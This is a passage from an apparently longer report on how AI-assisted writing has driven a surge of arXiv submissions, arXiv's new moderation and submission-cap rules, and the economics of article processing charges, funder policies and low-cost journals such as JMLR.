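Single-author papers have become more common. From 2022 to late 2025, about 29% of mathematics papers had one author, with little change from year to year. By September 2026, the share was 38%. In condensed matter physics, it rose from under 8% to almost 12%. The number of single-author papers increased by about 70% in both fields between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. In quantitative biology, it rose by 44% even though total output fell.

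Experimental particle physics, which Contaldi used as a control, had no such change in its share of single-author papers. Its papers mostly report measurements by large collaborations, so one person with a capable AI model can't easily replace the team, though this is more plausible in mathematics. Contaldi wonders whether established researchers are now finishing alone work they used to share with students, but arXiv's records don't include career stage.

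His own paper is an example of the trend. He is its only author, and an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft. The work took about three and three-quarter hours, and he thinks it would otherwise have taken at least a week.

### How far timing can identify the cause

Contaldi attributes the increase to AI models released in the last quarter of 2025 that could carry out long tasks with little supervision, which researchers then used to do whole pieces of research. Submissions began to climb two to four months after the releases. He points out that they grew most in fields where people can do the research at a desk. Submissions in theoretical particle physics grew by 4% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, while growth in experimental particle physics slowed from 14% to 11%, although the two groups share conferences and funders. Within mathematics,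 submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled between the two Septembers, while those in numerical analysis, which involves more computing, grew by 60%.

One difficulty is that mathematicians had the lowest use of a popular AI coding agent in the only survey Contaldi could find. He suggests that what matters is how well the tools perform a field's main task. The survey may also have been too early, since it covered use up to February 2026 and the break in mathematics came in March.

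The dates are a bigger problem. When Contaldi looked for a single break in each field separately, he found astrophysics speeding up in September 2024, economics in December 2024 and statistics in May 2025, all before the models he has in mind were released in November 2025. The shift to single authors in mathematics most likely began around September 2025, also too early for that release to have caused it. Gradual improvement in AI tools through 2025 might have caused the shift, and would fit the staggered dates better than one sudden event.

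He acknowledges that an unrelated change in the theoretical fields could produce the same pattern, though he doesn't know of one. AI tools are the most likely cause of most of the increase, because nothing else changed as much in so many fields at once. But submission counts don't show which papers researchers wrote with AI, or how good those papers are.

Kusumegi and colleagues, who include Ginsparg, followed individual authors in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025). They treated an author as having adopted a language model in the first month when one of the author's abstracts crossed a threshold for AI-like text. They reported that adopters' output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background.

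Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) criticised the dating rule in a comment that Contaldi summarises. An author who posts several papers in one month is more likely to have at least one flagged by the detector. If the detector wrongly flags one abstract in ten, a month with one paper has a 10% chance of becoming the adoption month, while a month with five papers has a 41% chance. The rule therefore tends to place adoption in busy months, even for people who never used a language model, and a comparison that begins in a busy month tends to show a rise. The rule also produced a positive effect in placebo tests, where there was no real adoption to cause one.

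The tools may still have raised output, but the range of 24% to 89% is probably too high, and the published figures are not enough to work out by how much. Contaldi avoids the problem by using the same calendar dates for everyone, so he can estimate only the change in total output, not what happens when a particular researcher starts using AI.

### How moderation and endorsement work

Authors choose a category when they upload a paper. If software or a moderator flags the paper for closer inspection, arXiv holds it back. Moderators can reject a paper, move it to another category, or add or remove secondary categories. Authors whose papers arXiv has declined can expect closer inspection of later submissions, and arXiv may restrict some of them to work that a conventional journal has published.

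An author can appeal a rejection, though arXiv sometimes requires that a journal accept the paper first. Once a paper is public, it normally stays public. arXiv can withdraw a paper that breaks its rules, but it considers requests for complete removal only when the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

Authors may use AI, but they must report significant use in the paper and cannot list a model as an author. Each named author is responsible for everything in the text, including invented references.

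The main constraint is the time moderators and staff have to process papers. As early as January 2017, arXiv moved its daily deadline from 16:00 to 14:00 US Eastern time because the growing number of papers left them too little time before the evening announcement. The monthly counts also seem to leave out much of their work. Contaldi found 39,267 public papers for September 2026, within 3% of arXiv's official count, so the official count can include few of the papers arXiv turned away. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates have risen and that the number of papers on hold has risen even faster.

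Before moderation, someone submitting to a subject area for the first time needs an endorsement from one established author in that area. The endorsement concerns the person more than the paper. According to arXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?*, the endorser must have posted a certain number of papers on arXiv, typically two to five, between three months and five years ago. The three-month gap keeps newcomers from immediately receiving requests to endorse others.

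Endorsers should know the author or see the paper. They have to check only that the paper suits the subject area and that the author knows the basic facts of the field, not that the paper is correct. They can also vote against someone, and arXiv keeps that vote confidential. The check is so light that it costs arXiv almost nothing, but it depends on endorsers refusing people they have doubts about.

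### Surveys, newcomers and translations

The first of the new rules came on 31 October 2025 and applied only to computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) explains that a survey of existing research, or a position paper arguing for an opinion, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before it can be submitted to arXiv. arXiv said it made the change because language models had made papers without new results especially quick to write. 404 Media reported that arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of its existing rules.

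Moderators can apply this rule quickly because they need only evidence of acceptance. But computer scientists can no longer use arXiv as a preprint server for these two kinds of paper, because peer review has to come first. This matters most for position papers, whose authors often want to influence a current debate. The biologist Prachee Avasthi, who campaigns for preprints, complained that even champions of open science were resorting to gatekeeping whenever AI worried them.

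arXiv tightened its endorsement rules on 21 January 2026. Until then, a first-time submitter with an email address from a reputable university or research institution needed no personal endorsement. Jones (2026) reports in *arXiv cuts down on AI slop* that every newcomer now needs one, but people who have already posted in the same section of arXiv do not. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to stop a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

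Getting an endorsement is a small obstacle for a doctoral student in machine learning, whose supervisor can usually provide one. It is harder for people who work alone or at a university where nobody in their field uses arXiv. Ginsparg had wanted his server to make geography and institutional rank matter less, and a rule that depends on whom an author knows somewhat undermines that aim. The rule has not visibly limited the number of papers. Single-author papers in mathematics, whose authors cannot rely on a co-author's account, rose from 1,142 in September 2025 to 3,049 a year later. Some of those authors had no doubt posted before, so the rule may still have kept out people who would have added to the total.

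In February 2026 arXiv began requiring an English version of every new paper. Authors can still post in another language, but the English text must come first. They may use machine translation if it is faithful to the original. According to Slator, which covers the translation industry, arXiv presented the rule as a way to widen access, since English is the main language of science.

Some mathematicians objected to the rule. In *ArXiv's latest language policy & governance*, Idrissi called it effectively a soft ban on publishing in other languages. He argued that mathematics depends on exact wording, and that arXiv was putting a machine's approximation ahead of a text its author had written carefully in French or Russian. He also doubted that arXiv was unable to find moderators for papers in those languages, and noted that its governing boards had no members from Africa, South America or Oceania.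 Translation software has improved a great deal, and authors who read English can correct the result, so the loss of accuracy may be small. But authors who don't read English well can't easily check the translation, even though arXiv holds them responsible for it. The rule affects machine learning researchers less because they already write almost entirely in English.

### A year's suspension for unchecked AI output

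In May 2026 Dietterich announced what he called a one-strike rule. Authors who submit a paper containing AI output that they plainly didn't check can lose the right to post for a year. The section chair must confirm each case, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv needs "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" before it bans an author, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Detection software identifies suspect papers, and readers can report those that get through. After the one-year ban, the author can apply to return. In some cases arXiv accepts only peer-reviewed work from the author at first, and typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

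arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, which is a strong reason for everyone on a paper to read it. There are exceptions. Some submitters have added people, or even entire scientific collaborations, without telling them, and arXiv treats this as serious misconduct by the submitter. If one member of a large collaboration posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

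The high standard protects honest authors, including those whose stilted style a detector might mistake for a machine's. It also means that the rule affects only careless people, not those who submit dull, AI-written papers with real references. The Next Web cites a study that found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. The study covers biomedical papers, and the rate on arXiv may be quite different. If it were the same, about 146 of September's 40,363 papers would have had an invented reference.

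Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quoted doubts about whether staff could enforce the policy at arXiv's scale. Sigurðsson says that many detection tools exist, but that testing one and putting it into service takes a lot of work, and that it soon stops being useful because the models improve and users adapt.

### Two submissions a month

The broadest rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new submissions per calendar month, in any field. arXiv also kept its limit of three active submissions at a time, which dates from 2024 according to 闻乐. A rejected paper counts towards the monthly limit because a moderator has had to deal with it, but a paper that the author withdraws before it goes public does not. The monthly limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so co-authors keep their own allowance.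 A separate rule limits revisions of existing papers to one a week after the fifth version.

Boboris said that before AI, how fast anyone could write independent papers had a practical limit, and moderators dealt individually with the few who went far beyond it. With AI, nobody is sure what a reasonable rate is. Boboris called the new cap a stopgap while arXiv works that out and improves its tools. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or roughly one for every four or five papers.

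arXiv also complained about quality. It was receiving more thin papers on narrow questions, more "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several, and more dense papers written by AI. Dietterich, who organised the 2018 pledge and now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that Gault quotes that a fairly small share of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks.

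In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi accepts that the pressure is real but thinks that the cap restricts the wrong people. If a small group causes the trouble, she argues, arXiv should restrict that group. A business that produces fake papers can rotate its submitters, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to find another submitter for the third or wait a month. A student posting the chapters of a thesis faces the same problem. Because rejections count towards the cap, authors may hold back anything a moderator might dislike, including the negative results and early findings that she thinks preprint servers exist to share. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

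She proposes more automation instead. Authors would attach data, code and a record of how they did the work, software would check whether the claims followed from them, and papers that passed would go through quickly. Honest researchers already have most of this material, and faking it convincingly for hundreds of papers would be hard. But someone would have to build the system and keep updating it as people found ways around it, which is the problem Sigurðsson describes. Proofs in pure mathematics also have no data to attach. A temporary cap is crude, but arXiv could introduce it immediately. arXiv's case is weaker because it set no conditions for lifting the cap.

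In machine learning, the limit will probably matter most just before the big conference deadlines, when a group may finish several papers in the same week. Most papers in the field have several authors, so a group with enough endorsed members can divide the submissions among them, but people who work alone can't do this.

### The first month under the cap

The cap has not stopped the growth so far. October's 42,152 submissions were 4% above September's, and both months had 22 weekdays. By 23 October, Contaldi had noticed that submissions per weekday were at or above the September rate.

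He had also estimated the cap's possible effect in mathematics. A limit of two can affect a paper only if at least one of its authors is on three or more that month, which was true of 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026. The real effect should be much smaller, because the first two papers still go through and a co-author can submit the third. Most of the increase came from people with one or two papers each, whom the cap does not affect.

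This seems to contradict Dietterich's account of a few authors swamping the system, but both can be right. Contaldi saw only papers that arXiv had made public, which exclude the worst submissions. Those may well take up more of a moderator's time than the good ones, so the cap could spare moderators a lot of work while the public count keeps rising. Contaldi's breakdown also covers only mathematics, and machine learning may have a different mix of authors.

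One month is also a short time in which to judge the cap. Submissions were already climbing steeply in the summer, particularly in mathematics, so October's total might have been even higher without it. A better measure would be how many papers moderators now have on hold and how long authors wait for a decision.

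## Article processing charges: how the fees work and who pays them

Neither arXiv nor the three big machine learning conferences charge a fee to make a paper free to read. Many journals do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that runs many other computer science conferences, has also charged one since January 2026. ACM's list prices start at $700 for a conference paper. The most expensive journals charge more than $12,000 for an article.

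### Who sets the price and who pays it

The publisher sets the charge, usually as a flat rate for each journal, and sends the bill once the editor has accepted the paper. Authors seldom pay it out of their own pockets. A researcher may be able to charge the fee to a grant, or a university library may have paid in advance through an agreement with the publisher. Authors without either option have to find the money elsewhere or ask for a waiver.

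Paying the fee from a grant leaves a researcher less money for equipment or travel. When a library has already paid, a $4,000 journal costs the researcher no more than a $2,000 one, so they have little reason to look at the price.

Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*, found that the median article carried a higher charge than the median journal listed in 2025. Among gold journals, the median listed charge was $2,160, but the median article carried a charge of about $2,900. Among hybrid journals, the figures were $3,550 and $3,810. The gap was especially wide at MDPI, a large publisher that runs only gold journals, where the median journal charged $1,450 and the median article cost $3,140.

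Authors publish disproportionately in the more expensive journals. They may be ignoring prices, or they may choose a prestigious journal because a paper there can help them win a job or a grant worth far more than the fee. Publishers may also charge more at journals that are already popular. Price lists and article counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the fee has to cover

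Publishers say that the fees pay for real work. ACM's *Why Open Doesn’t Mean Free* (2025) lists peer review, editing, the computer systems that store and deliver papers, and checks for plagiarism and machine-written text, which it says are getting harder. A journal also spends money on papers it rejects, and their authors usually pay nothing. The fee it needs to break even is roughly:

fee = cost of handling a submission ÷ share of submissions accepted + cost of publishing an accepted paper

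Suppose, as an invented example, that handling a submission costs $200 and publishing an accepted paper costs another $400. A journal that accepts half its submissions needs to charge $800 per published paper to cover its costs, while one that accepts 5% needs to charge $4,400. The best argument for high fees at selective journals is that they also cover the cost of handling rejected papers.

Article processing charges give journals a reason to accept more papers. Once a journal has paid for a paper's review, it collects the fee only if it accepts the paper. A subscription journal earns about the same whether it accepts or rejects a paper, at least in the short run.

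MDPI and Frontiers, another publisher with only gold journals, both grew quickly on fees, but critics objected to their reliance on special issues. In March 2023, Web of Science, an index that many universities use to judge journals, dropped a number of titles over threats to the integrity of the scholarly record. Frontiers published 29.7% fewer articles in 2023 than in 2022, and Matthias and colleagues estimate that its fee income fell by 25.4%. Wiley closed 19 journals from its Hindawi imprint after paper mills, which sell fake papers, had compromised them. So a publisher that accepts too many papers can lose authors, though the loss may come late, as Wiley's estimated income from gold journals shows no dip.

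Switching to gold open access does not automatically make a journal publish more papers. Bautista-Puig, Lopez-Illescas and colleagues (2020), in *Do journals flipping to Gold Open Access show an OA Citation or Publication Advantage?*, studied two sets of journals, one of 119 and one of 100, that had switched between 2000 and 2013. They found no gain in the number of papers compared with control journals. However, some gold journals charge no fee, and an average across long-established journals is weak evidence about publishers that built their whole business on fees.

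It is much harder to say how closely prices follow costs. ACM's defence doesn't give the cost of each task, and reviewers at most journals work for free. Between 2022 and 2024, MDPI's output fell by 17.4%, but its estimated inflation-adjusted income stayed between $620 million and $630 million a year, so its average charge per article must have risen by about a fifth. Better checks against fake papers may account for some of the increase, but MDPI probably has considerable freedom over its prices if it can collect a fifth more per article while losing authors.

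### Paying twice for hybrid journals

A university can pay twice for a hybrid journal, once for a subscription to read it and again for its researchers to publish openly in it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, objects to public money being spent this way. It said one publishing group reportedly received more than $2 million a year from NIH in subscriptions, and tens of millions more in article charges.

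Publishers and libraries have tried to solve this with "read and publish" agreements, also called transformative agreements. The library pays one sum for its subscription and the charges for its university's authors. This usually depends on how much the university publishes or on what it used to spend on subscriptions. Canada's national library consortium, for example, has an agreement with Elsevier that covers fees in more than 1,800 hybrid journals.

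Libraries and publishers meant these agreements to last only until journals became fully open. So far they seem to have strengthened the hybrid model. Springer Nature says its agreements produced ten times as many open articles in 2024 as authors did by choosing the option individually. Across the 14 publishers that Matthias and colleagues studied, open articles increased by 427% in hybrid journals and 197% in gold journals between 2019 and 2025. Readers whose library has no agreement can read the open articles but still need a subscription for the rest.

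### How much authors and institutions spend

Publishers don't reveal their total income from these charges, so researchers have to estimate it. Haustein and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access*, did so for Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI, PLOS, Springer Nature and Wiley. They multiplied each journal's list price for each year by the number of open access articles it published that year, using counts from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers. They estimated a total of $8.35 billion for 2019 to 2023, or $8.97 billion in 2023 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, annual spending nearly tripled from $910 million in 2019 to $2.54 billion in 2023.

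Using each year's own prices improved on some earlier estimates, which had exaggerated past spending by applying current prices to old articles. Matthias and colleagues, who include much of the same team, have since extended the count to 14 publishers and to 2025. The new total is $15.08 billion at the prices of the time, or $16.22 billion in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Gold, in millions of 2025 dollars | Hybrid | Total |
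|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 684 | 243 | 927 |
| 2021 | 1,414 | 590 | 2,004 |
| 2023 | 1,725 | 948 | 2,673 |
| 2025 | 2,394 | 1,343 | 3,736 |

Spending on article processing charges quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, mostly because the number of articles rose to 3.4 times its 2019 level. The average charge rose by about 19% after inflation. A small part of the growth reflects missing data, since the price lists for Oxford University Press and De Gruyter begin only in 2021. Five publishers (Elsevier, Springer Nature, MDPI, Wiley and Frontiers) received 87% of the 2025 total.

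Both estimates assume that publishers charged the list price for every article, which is the main source of uncertainty. Some authors get waivers or discounts, and many publish under agreements whose terms are secret. Matthias and colleagues cite a comparison with invoices reported by universities, in which list prices were on average 20% higher than the amounts paid. If that held everywhere, the total for 2019 to 2025 would be about $12.6 billion instead of $15.08 billion. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out Taylor & Francis, one of the largest commercial publishers, because it doesn't publish a full price list. Two members of the team have a financial interest in a lawsuit against four of the publishers over charges. The team's data and code are public, so others can check the calculations.

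### What machine learning authors pay

Authors who publish outside machine learning's free conferences and journals face very different prices.

| Venue | Charge for one open article |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, JMLR, TMLR | None, though the conferences charge for registration |
| ACM conference | $250 or $350 in 2026; list price $700 or $1,000 |
| ACM journal | $950 or $1,450 in 2026; list price $1,300 or $1,800 |
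| IEEE gold journal, median | $2,080 in 2025 |
| IEEE hybrid journal, median | $2,650 in 2025 |
| *Nature* | $12,850 in 2026 |

The lower ACM price applies when at least one author is a member. IEEE, the engineers' society, publishes *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading computer vision journal. The figure for *Nature* comes from the Federation of American Scientists. Thousands of researchers pledged in 2018 to avoid *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its fee is probably about the same as that of *Nature*, since Springer Nature set one price for its Nature-branded journals when it introduced the charge. Authors in hybrid journals can often avoid the fee by publishing behind the paywall and posting a copy on arXiv.

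Until the end of 2025, ACM earned much of its publishing income from libraries that paid to read its papers. On 1 January 2026 it made all its papers free to read and moved the cost to the institutions whose researchers write them. An institution can join ACM Open, which charges it a fixed annual fee based on its average output over the previous three years and lets its researchers publish as many papers as they like. If the corresponding author's institution hasn't joined, the authors pay a charge for each paper unless they qualify for a waiver. They can split the charge or pass it to someone else.

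When Delman explained the change to conference organisers in *ACM's Transition to Full Open Access*, more than 2,600 institutions had joined, and they accounted for about 76% of ACM's conference papers. The Web Conference's *ACM APC Policy* later reported more than 2,700 institutions but only about 75% of papers, so the latest to join were probably small. ACM is subsidising the reduced 2026 prices from its own funds. Authors will pay the full amount from 2027, according to ACM SIGDOC's *ACM Transition to Open Access* (2025).

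### A group with three papers a year

Consider a research group that publishes three ACM conference papers a year. What it pays depends almost entirely on where it works.

| The group's position | Cost to the group in 2026 | Cost at list price, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the charge, no ACM member among the authors | $1,050 | $3,000 |
| Pays the charge, a member on each paper | $750 | $2,100 |
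| Works in a country with a 50% discount, a member on each paper | $375 | $1,050 |
| Has a full waiver | $0 | $0 |
| Works at a university in ACM Open | $0 | $0 |

Sometimes the university pays. Computing in the Liberal Arts' *ACM Open Discussion*, written for small American colleges, lists ACM's lowest rates. A college with up to three ACM papers a year pays either $6,000 or its "read spend" ($15 for each ACM article its people viewed), whichever is lower. A college with four to seven papers pays $9,500.

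If these three papers are the college's whole output, paying for each at the members' list price costs $2,100 in total. Joining is cheaper only if the college's staff and students viewed fewer than 140 articles. Even seven conference papers by non-members would cost $7,000, well below the $9,500 fee. A small college therefore has little financial reason to join, which may be why the last quarter of papers is proving difficult to cover. It might still join so that its researchers don't have to find the money each time.

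The same three papers would cost $7,950 at IEEE's median hybrid price and $38,550 at *Nature*'s.

### Astrophysics, where authors use arXiv and still pay

Like machine learning researchers, astrophysicists post nearly all their papers on arXiv, but they rely on journals for peer review. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (Lewis, Shah and Alfred, 2026) looked at all 18,660 papers posted in arXiv's astrophysics section in 2025 and found 10,140 of them in journals. Using the journals' prices, with page charges and national discounts where they applied, it estimated that the field spent about $17 million on publication, or around $2,400 a paper. For comparison, it put the cost of the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, at about $24 million.

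The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that every author paid for gold open access. An author can often publish behind a paywall for less and rely on the arXiv copy to reach readers. But at $2,400 per paper, $17 million covers only about 7,100 papers, so the total seems to leave out some of the 10,140. The figures are only a rough guide to scale.

Only 231 of the journal papers (2.3%) appeared in diamond journals, which charge neither authors nor readers. Machine learning authors mostly avoid the fees because the venues that review and accept their papers are free, as arXiv is. arXiv alone wouldn't have been enough, because in astrophysics free preprints have existed alongside paid journals for more than thirty years without replacing them.

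### Waivers and the authors they miss

Article processing charges make papers free to read but harder to publish, especially for authors at universities in poorer countries. Most large publishers offer waivers or discounts. Under ACM's *Policy on Geographic APC Waivers and Discounts*, authors pay nothing if their country is covered by ACM's agreements with EIFL or Research4Life, two organisations that negotiate access for poorer countries. Authors in other lower-middle-income countries, as the World Bank defines them, pay half. The many countries with full waivers on ACM's *List of Countries Qualifying for APC Waivers* include Afghanistan, Angola and Bangladesh.

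These terms are fairly generous, but they have limits. The agreement described in EIFL's *ACM Free Open Access Publishing* runs only to the end of 2027. The country discount depends on where the corresponding author works, so a team spread over several countries may pay more or less depending on whom it chooses for that role. Other publishers restrict discounts to some of their journals. The American Chemical Society's *Special Country Pricing* applies only to its fully open journals, and an author in a lower-middle-income country still pays between $965 and $1,750.

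Country-based fee rules also don't help people without funding in rich countries. In the Real-Time Rendering blog post *Gold, aka, Sorta, Open Access for ACM's Digital Library*, a graphics specialist worried about independent authors in particular. Delman, ACM's director of publications, replied that they could apply for a hardship waiver, but ACM's notice to authors describes waivers as rare.

It is unclear how many researchers the fees exclude. Most publishers don't release detailed figures on the waivers they grant to individuals, and someone who decides not to submit because of the price leaves no record. A low number of papers from poor countries wouldn't show how many researchers the fees exclude, since researchers there also have less money for the research itself. Ryus and Melnick (2026), in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, argue that rules which open papers to readers may create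 new barriers for those who cannot afford to publish. That seems very likely where no waiver applies, but they reason from incentives rather than measuring the effect.

### Funders who require open access but resist the fees

Funders pay for much of the research, and their grants cover many of the charges. In 2018, a group of mostly European funders launched Plan S, which since 2021 has required immediate open access to the papers they fund. The group refused to pay hybrid charges except under agreements meant to turn journals fully open, and said it would stop supporting those agreements after 2024. Estimated hybrid spending still rose by 15% after inflation in 2025, perhaps because university libraries pay for most of the agreements and can continue them without the funders.

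In January 2025 the Gates Foundation stopped paying article processing charges and began requiring its grant holders to post preprints. This saves the foundation money and gets papers out early, but a grant holder who wants to publish in a gold journal must find another way to pay.

In the United States, a 2013 policy allowed publishers to keep federally funded papers behind a paywall for up to 12 months. Nelson (2022), in *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, told agencies to end that delay by 31 December 2025, and the change is now in force. Authors can comply without a fee by depositing the accepted manuscript in a public repository. But Shaw (2026), in *Ready to Publish?*, a guide from a medical library, warns that relatively few journals permit this immediately and that some now require paid open access. Matthias and colleagues add that publishers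 have begun to charge for repository copies. Twenter (2026), in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*, reports an analysis that found NIH's version of the rule could cost $104 million a year in article charges.

In July 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, responded with a plan to cap the publication costs that NIH grants would pay from the 2026 fiscal year. Commenting on the plan, FABBS (2025), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, said publishers might accept more papers to make up for lower fees, and cheaper journals might raise their prices to the cap. It also said that if expensive journals didn't cut their fees, only well-funded scientists could afford to publish in them. All three effects are plausible, and the first follows directly from charging per accepted paper. NIH had set no date for a final policy when FABBS wrote,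 and in August 2026 Shaw still described the charges as an allowable use of grants.

By then the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed much stricter rules for federal grants in every field, in a draft published on 29 May 2026. Researchers can now generally charge publication fees to a grant. The draft would forbid this unless a law requires the payment or the agency approves it in advance, case by case. OMB reasoned that publication is "not inherently necessary" to most awards and may mainly serve professional or reputational interests. The New York Academy of Sciences' *Comment on OMB Proposal* (2026) rejected this view as a misunderstanding of how science works.

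The Biophysical Society says that the draft conflicts with the government's own demand for open papers. A free copy in a repository meets that demand, so the conflict is less direct than it sounds. SPARC's *2026 OMB Proposed Updates to 2 CFR Part 200* (2026) explains that the draft doesn't change the government's licence to work it funds, which takes priority over any later contract with a publisher. However, the licence doesn't require a journal to accept a paper whose author won't pay. SPARC, a library coalition that campaigns for open access, agrees in principle with moving federal money away from commercial fees, but it opposes the draft because the wording is vague and political appointees would have more say over exceptions.

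The two sides also disagree about what the draft would prohibit. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Proposed Uniform Guidance Revisions Would Eliminate Journal Subscriptions and APCs* (2026) interprets it as also barring universities from recovering journal subscription costs through the overheads they add to grants. SPARC thinks universities could probably still do this, but in June 2026 it was planning to ask OMB for clarification.

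If the ban goes ahead, universities and researchers will have to pay the charges themselves or publish elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would shift $125 million to $185 million a year in costs for research awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) alone. It multiplied 8,535 awards by about six publications each and by NIH's estimate of the average cost per publication, roughly $2,600 to $3,100. The true figure is probably lower, because NSF funds a lot of computer science, where many papers carry no charge or a much smaller one.

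OMB had intended the rules to take effect on 1 October, for new awards. McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* that they were still only a proposal in early December. Under the rules, an American machine learning group could still publish at NeurIPS or in JMLR without a fee, but would need money from outside its grants to pay an ACM or IEEE charge. PLOS (2026), a nonprofit publisher that also objects to the ban on fees, says the rules would restrict conference participation. That may matter more to such a group, because an accepted machine learning conference paper must have a registered author.

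## What free publication costs and who bears it

A machine learning author can post a paper on arXiv and publish it in JMLR for free. Someone still has to run the servers, check the submissions and review the papers. Foundations, universities and conference attendees pay for some of this work, and researchers do most of the rest unpaid.

### arXiv's budget

arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, twice as much as two years earlier, and ran a deficit of $297,000. A little over half of the money went on staff. Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, the part of Cornell that housed arXiv until July 2026, told Jones (2026) that arXiv had 27 staff and had added 284,000 articles in 2025.

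Dividing the spending by the number of articles gives about $24 per submission. The fiscal year and the calendar year overlap by only six months, so this is approximate. The money came from these sources:

| Source | Fiscal 2025 | Per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and research grants | $3.67 million | $13 |
| Gifts and membership fees | $1.66 million | $6 |
| Cornell's support in kind | $0.82 million | $3 |
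| Other income | $0.25 million | $1 |
| Deficit, which Cornell helped to cover | $0.30 million | $1 |

The $24 is an average, and handling one more paper costs much less. The spending behind that average includes $1.2 million for projects that particular sponsors wanted and $1.35 million for overheads such as buildings and personnel administration. Without those two items, the average is about $15.

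But the $24 doesn't count the volunteer moderators' time. If they averaged five minutes per submission, which is only a guess, they would have worked about 23,700 hours in 2025. That equals about 13 full-time jobs, half as many as arXiv has paid staff.

According to arXiv figures reported by Physics World at the time, about $7 per submission would have covered the archive's 2010 budget. The cost per paper has since more than doubled, even after inflation, although a larger archive should be able to spread its fixed costs over more papers. Some of the increase comes from replacing old software. According to Physics Today, engineers have been moving three million articles to the cloud and rewriting code from arXiv's early years.

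Science (2026) reported that more than 270 organisations, including library consortia and research institutions, pay membership fees of up to $10,000 a year. The standard fee depends on how many papers an institution's researchers submit. Membership is voluntary, and researchers at universities that don't pay get the same service.

Now that arXiv is independent, it has to replace Cornell's in-kind support, which it had expected to be worth $1.9 million in its last year there. In September Boboris (2026) announced that Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment would give $17.2 million over three to five years, or $3.4 million to $5.7 million a year. arXiv's budget for its last year at Cornell was $8.8 million. An adviser at the Simons Foundation had said in May that arXiv had raised enough for all its expected needs in the first three years.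 But monthly submissions rose from just over 30,000 in March to 40,363 in September, so those needs may well be larger than expected.

### How JMLR publishes a paper for a few dollars

JMLR costs much less to run than arXiv, at least in money. Around 2011, Yann LeCun praised the journal online for charging neither readers nor authors. Kent Anderson, a journal publisher, replied that MIT was probably paying for it and the editors probably drew salaries. Shieber (2012) answered him in *An efficient journal* by adding up the journal's costs.

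The total cost was less than $10,000 for the almost 1,000 articles JMLR had published since it began, or about $10 each. The biggest expense was an accountant for the journal's tax-exemption paperwork. Leslie Kaelbling, the founding editor, paid about $15 a year for the web address herself. MIT provided a web server, worth tens of dollars a month, and a few hours of an assistant's time each year. Kaelbling then pointed out that she had overstated the journal's donations, and Shieber cut the estimate to about $6.50 an article.

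He described the volunteers' work as by far the largest cost but didn't put a price on it. The editors were professors with other jobs, and a student looked after the website. Publishers usually pay for typesetting and copy-editing, but JMLR's authors typeset their own papers, and nobody copy-edited them beyond what reviewers happened to notice.

Shieber had a financial interest in the journal whose costs he was accounting for. He owned the company that sold JMLR's printed edition, and he kept the revenue. Anderson objected to this and pointed out that the journal had lost its tax-exempt status after filing its paperwork late, which he thought a professional staff would have prevented. Kaelbling blamed her own "minor incompetence". Anderson was right that volunteers can neglect administrative work, but he had been wrong about the salaries and how much MIT was contributing.

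*Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) gives newer figures, but no new total cost per paper. MIT's free hosting would have cost about $100 a month commercially, or roughly $4 for each of the 290 papers JMLR published in 2021. By then the journal's only paid worker was a part-time editorial assistant. Its 1,938 active reviewers and 133 action editors, the senior researchers who find reviewers and make decisions, were all volunteers.

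The journal's growth has increased the workload of its action editors, who handled an average of 4.5 submissions each in 2010 and 11.7 in 2020. Authors also wait longer for a first round of reviews, and the median wait had reached 187 days by 2021.

Other volunteer-run journals have low costs too. Katz, Barba and colleagues (2019), in *Cost models for running an online open journal*, estimated that their software journal would cost no more than $100 a paper even if it paid for the services it got free. *The Economics of Findings* (2021) put the costs of a small transport journal at about $65 an article plus $1,966 a year, which comes to about $104 an article at 50 articles a year.

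The median charge for an article in a gold journal is about $2,900, but the difference between that and JMLR's costs isn't all profit. A commercial publisher has to pay for staff and offices, which JMLR's editors get from their universities. Shieber acknowledged that computer scientists are unusually well placed to run a journal cheaply, because they can build the software themselves and are used to typesetting their own work. But he argued that journals in other fields could still cost far less than the roughly $5,000 per article that publishers were then taking in.

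### What it costs to present a paper

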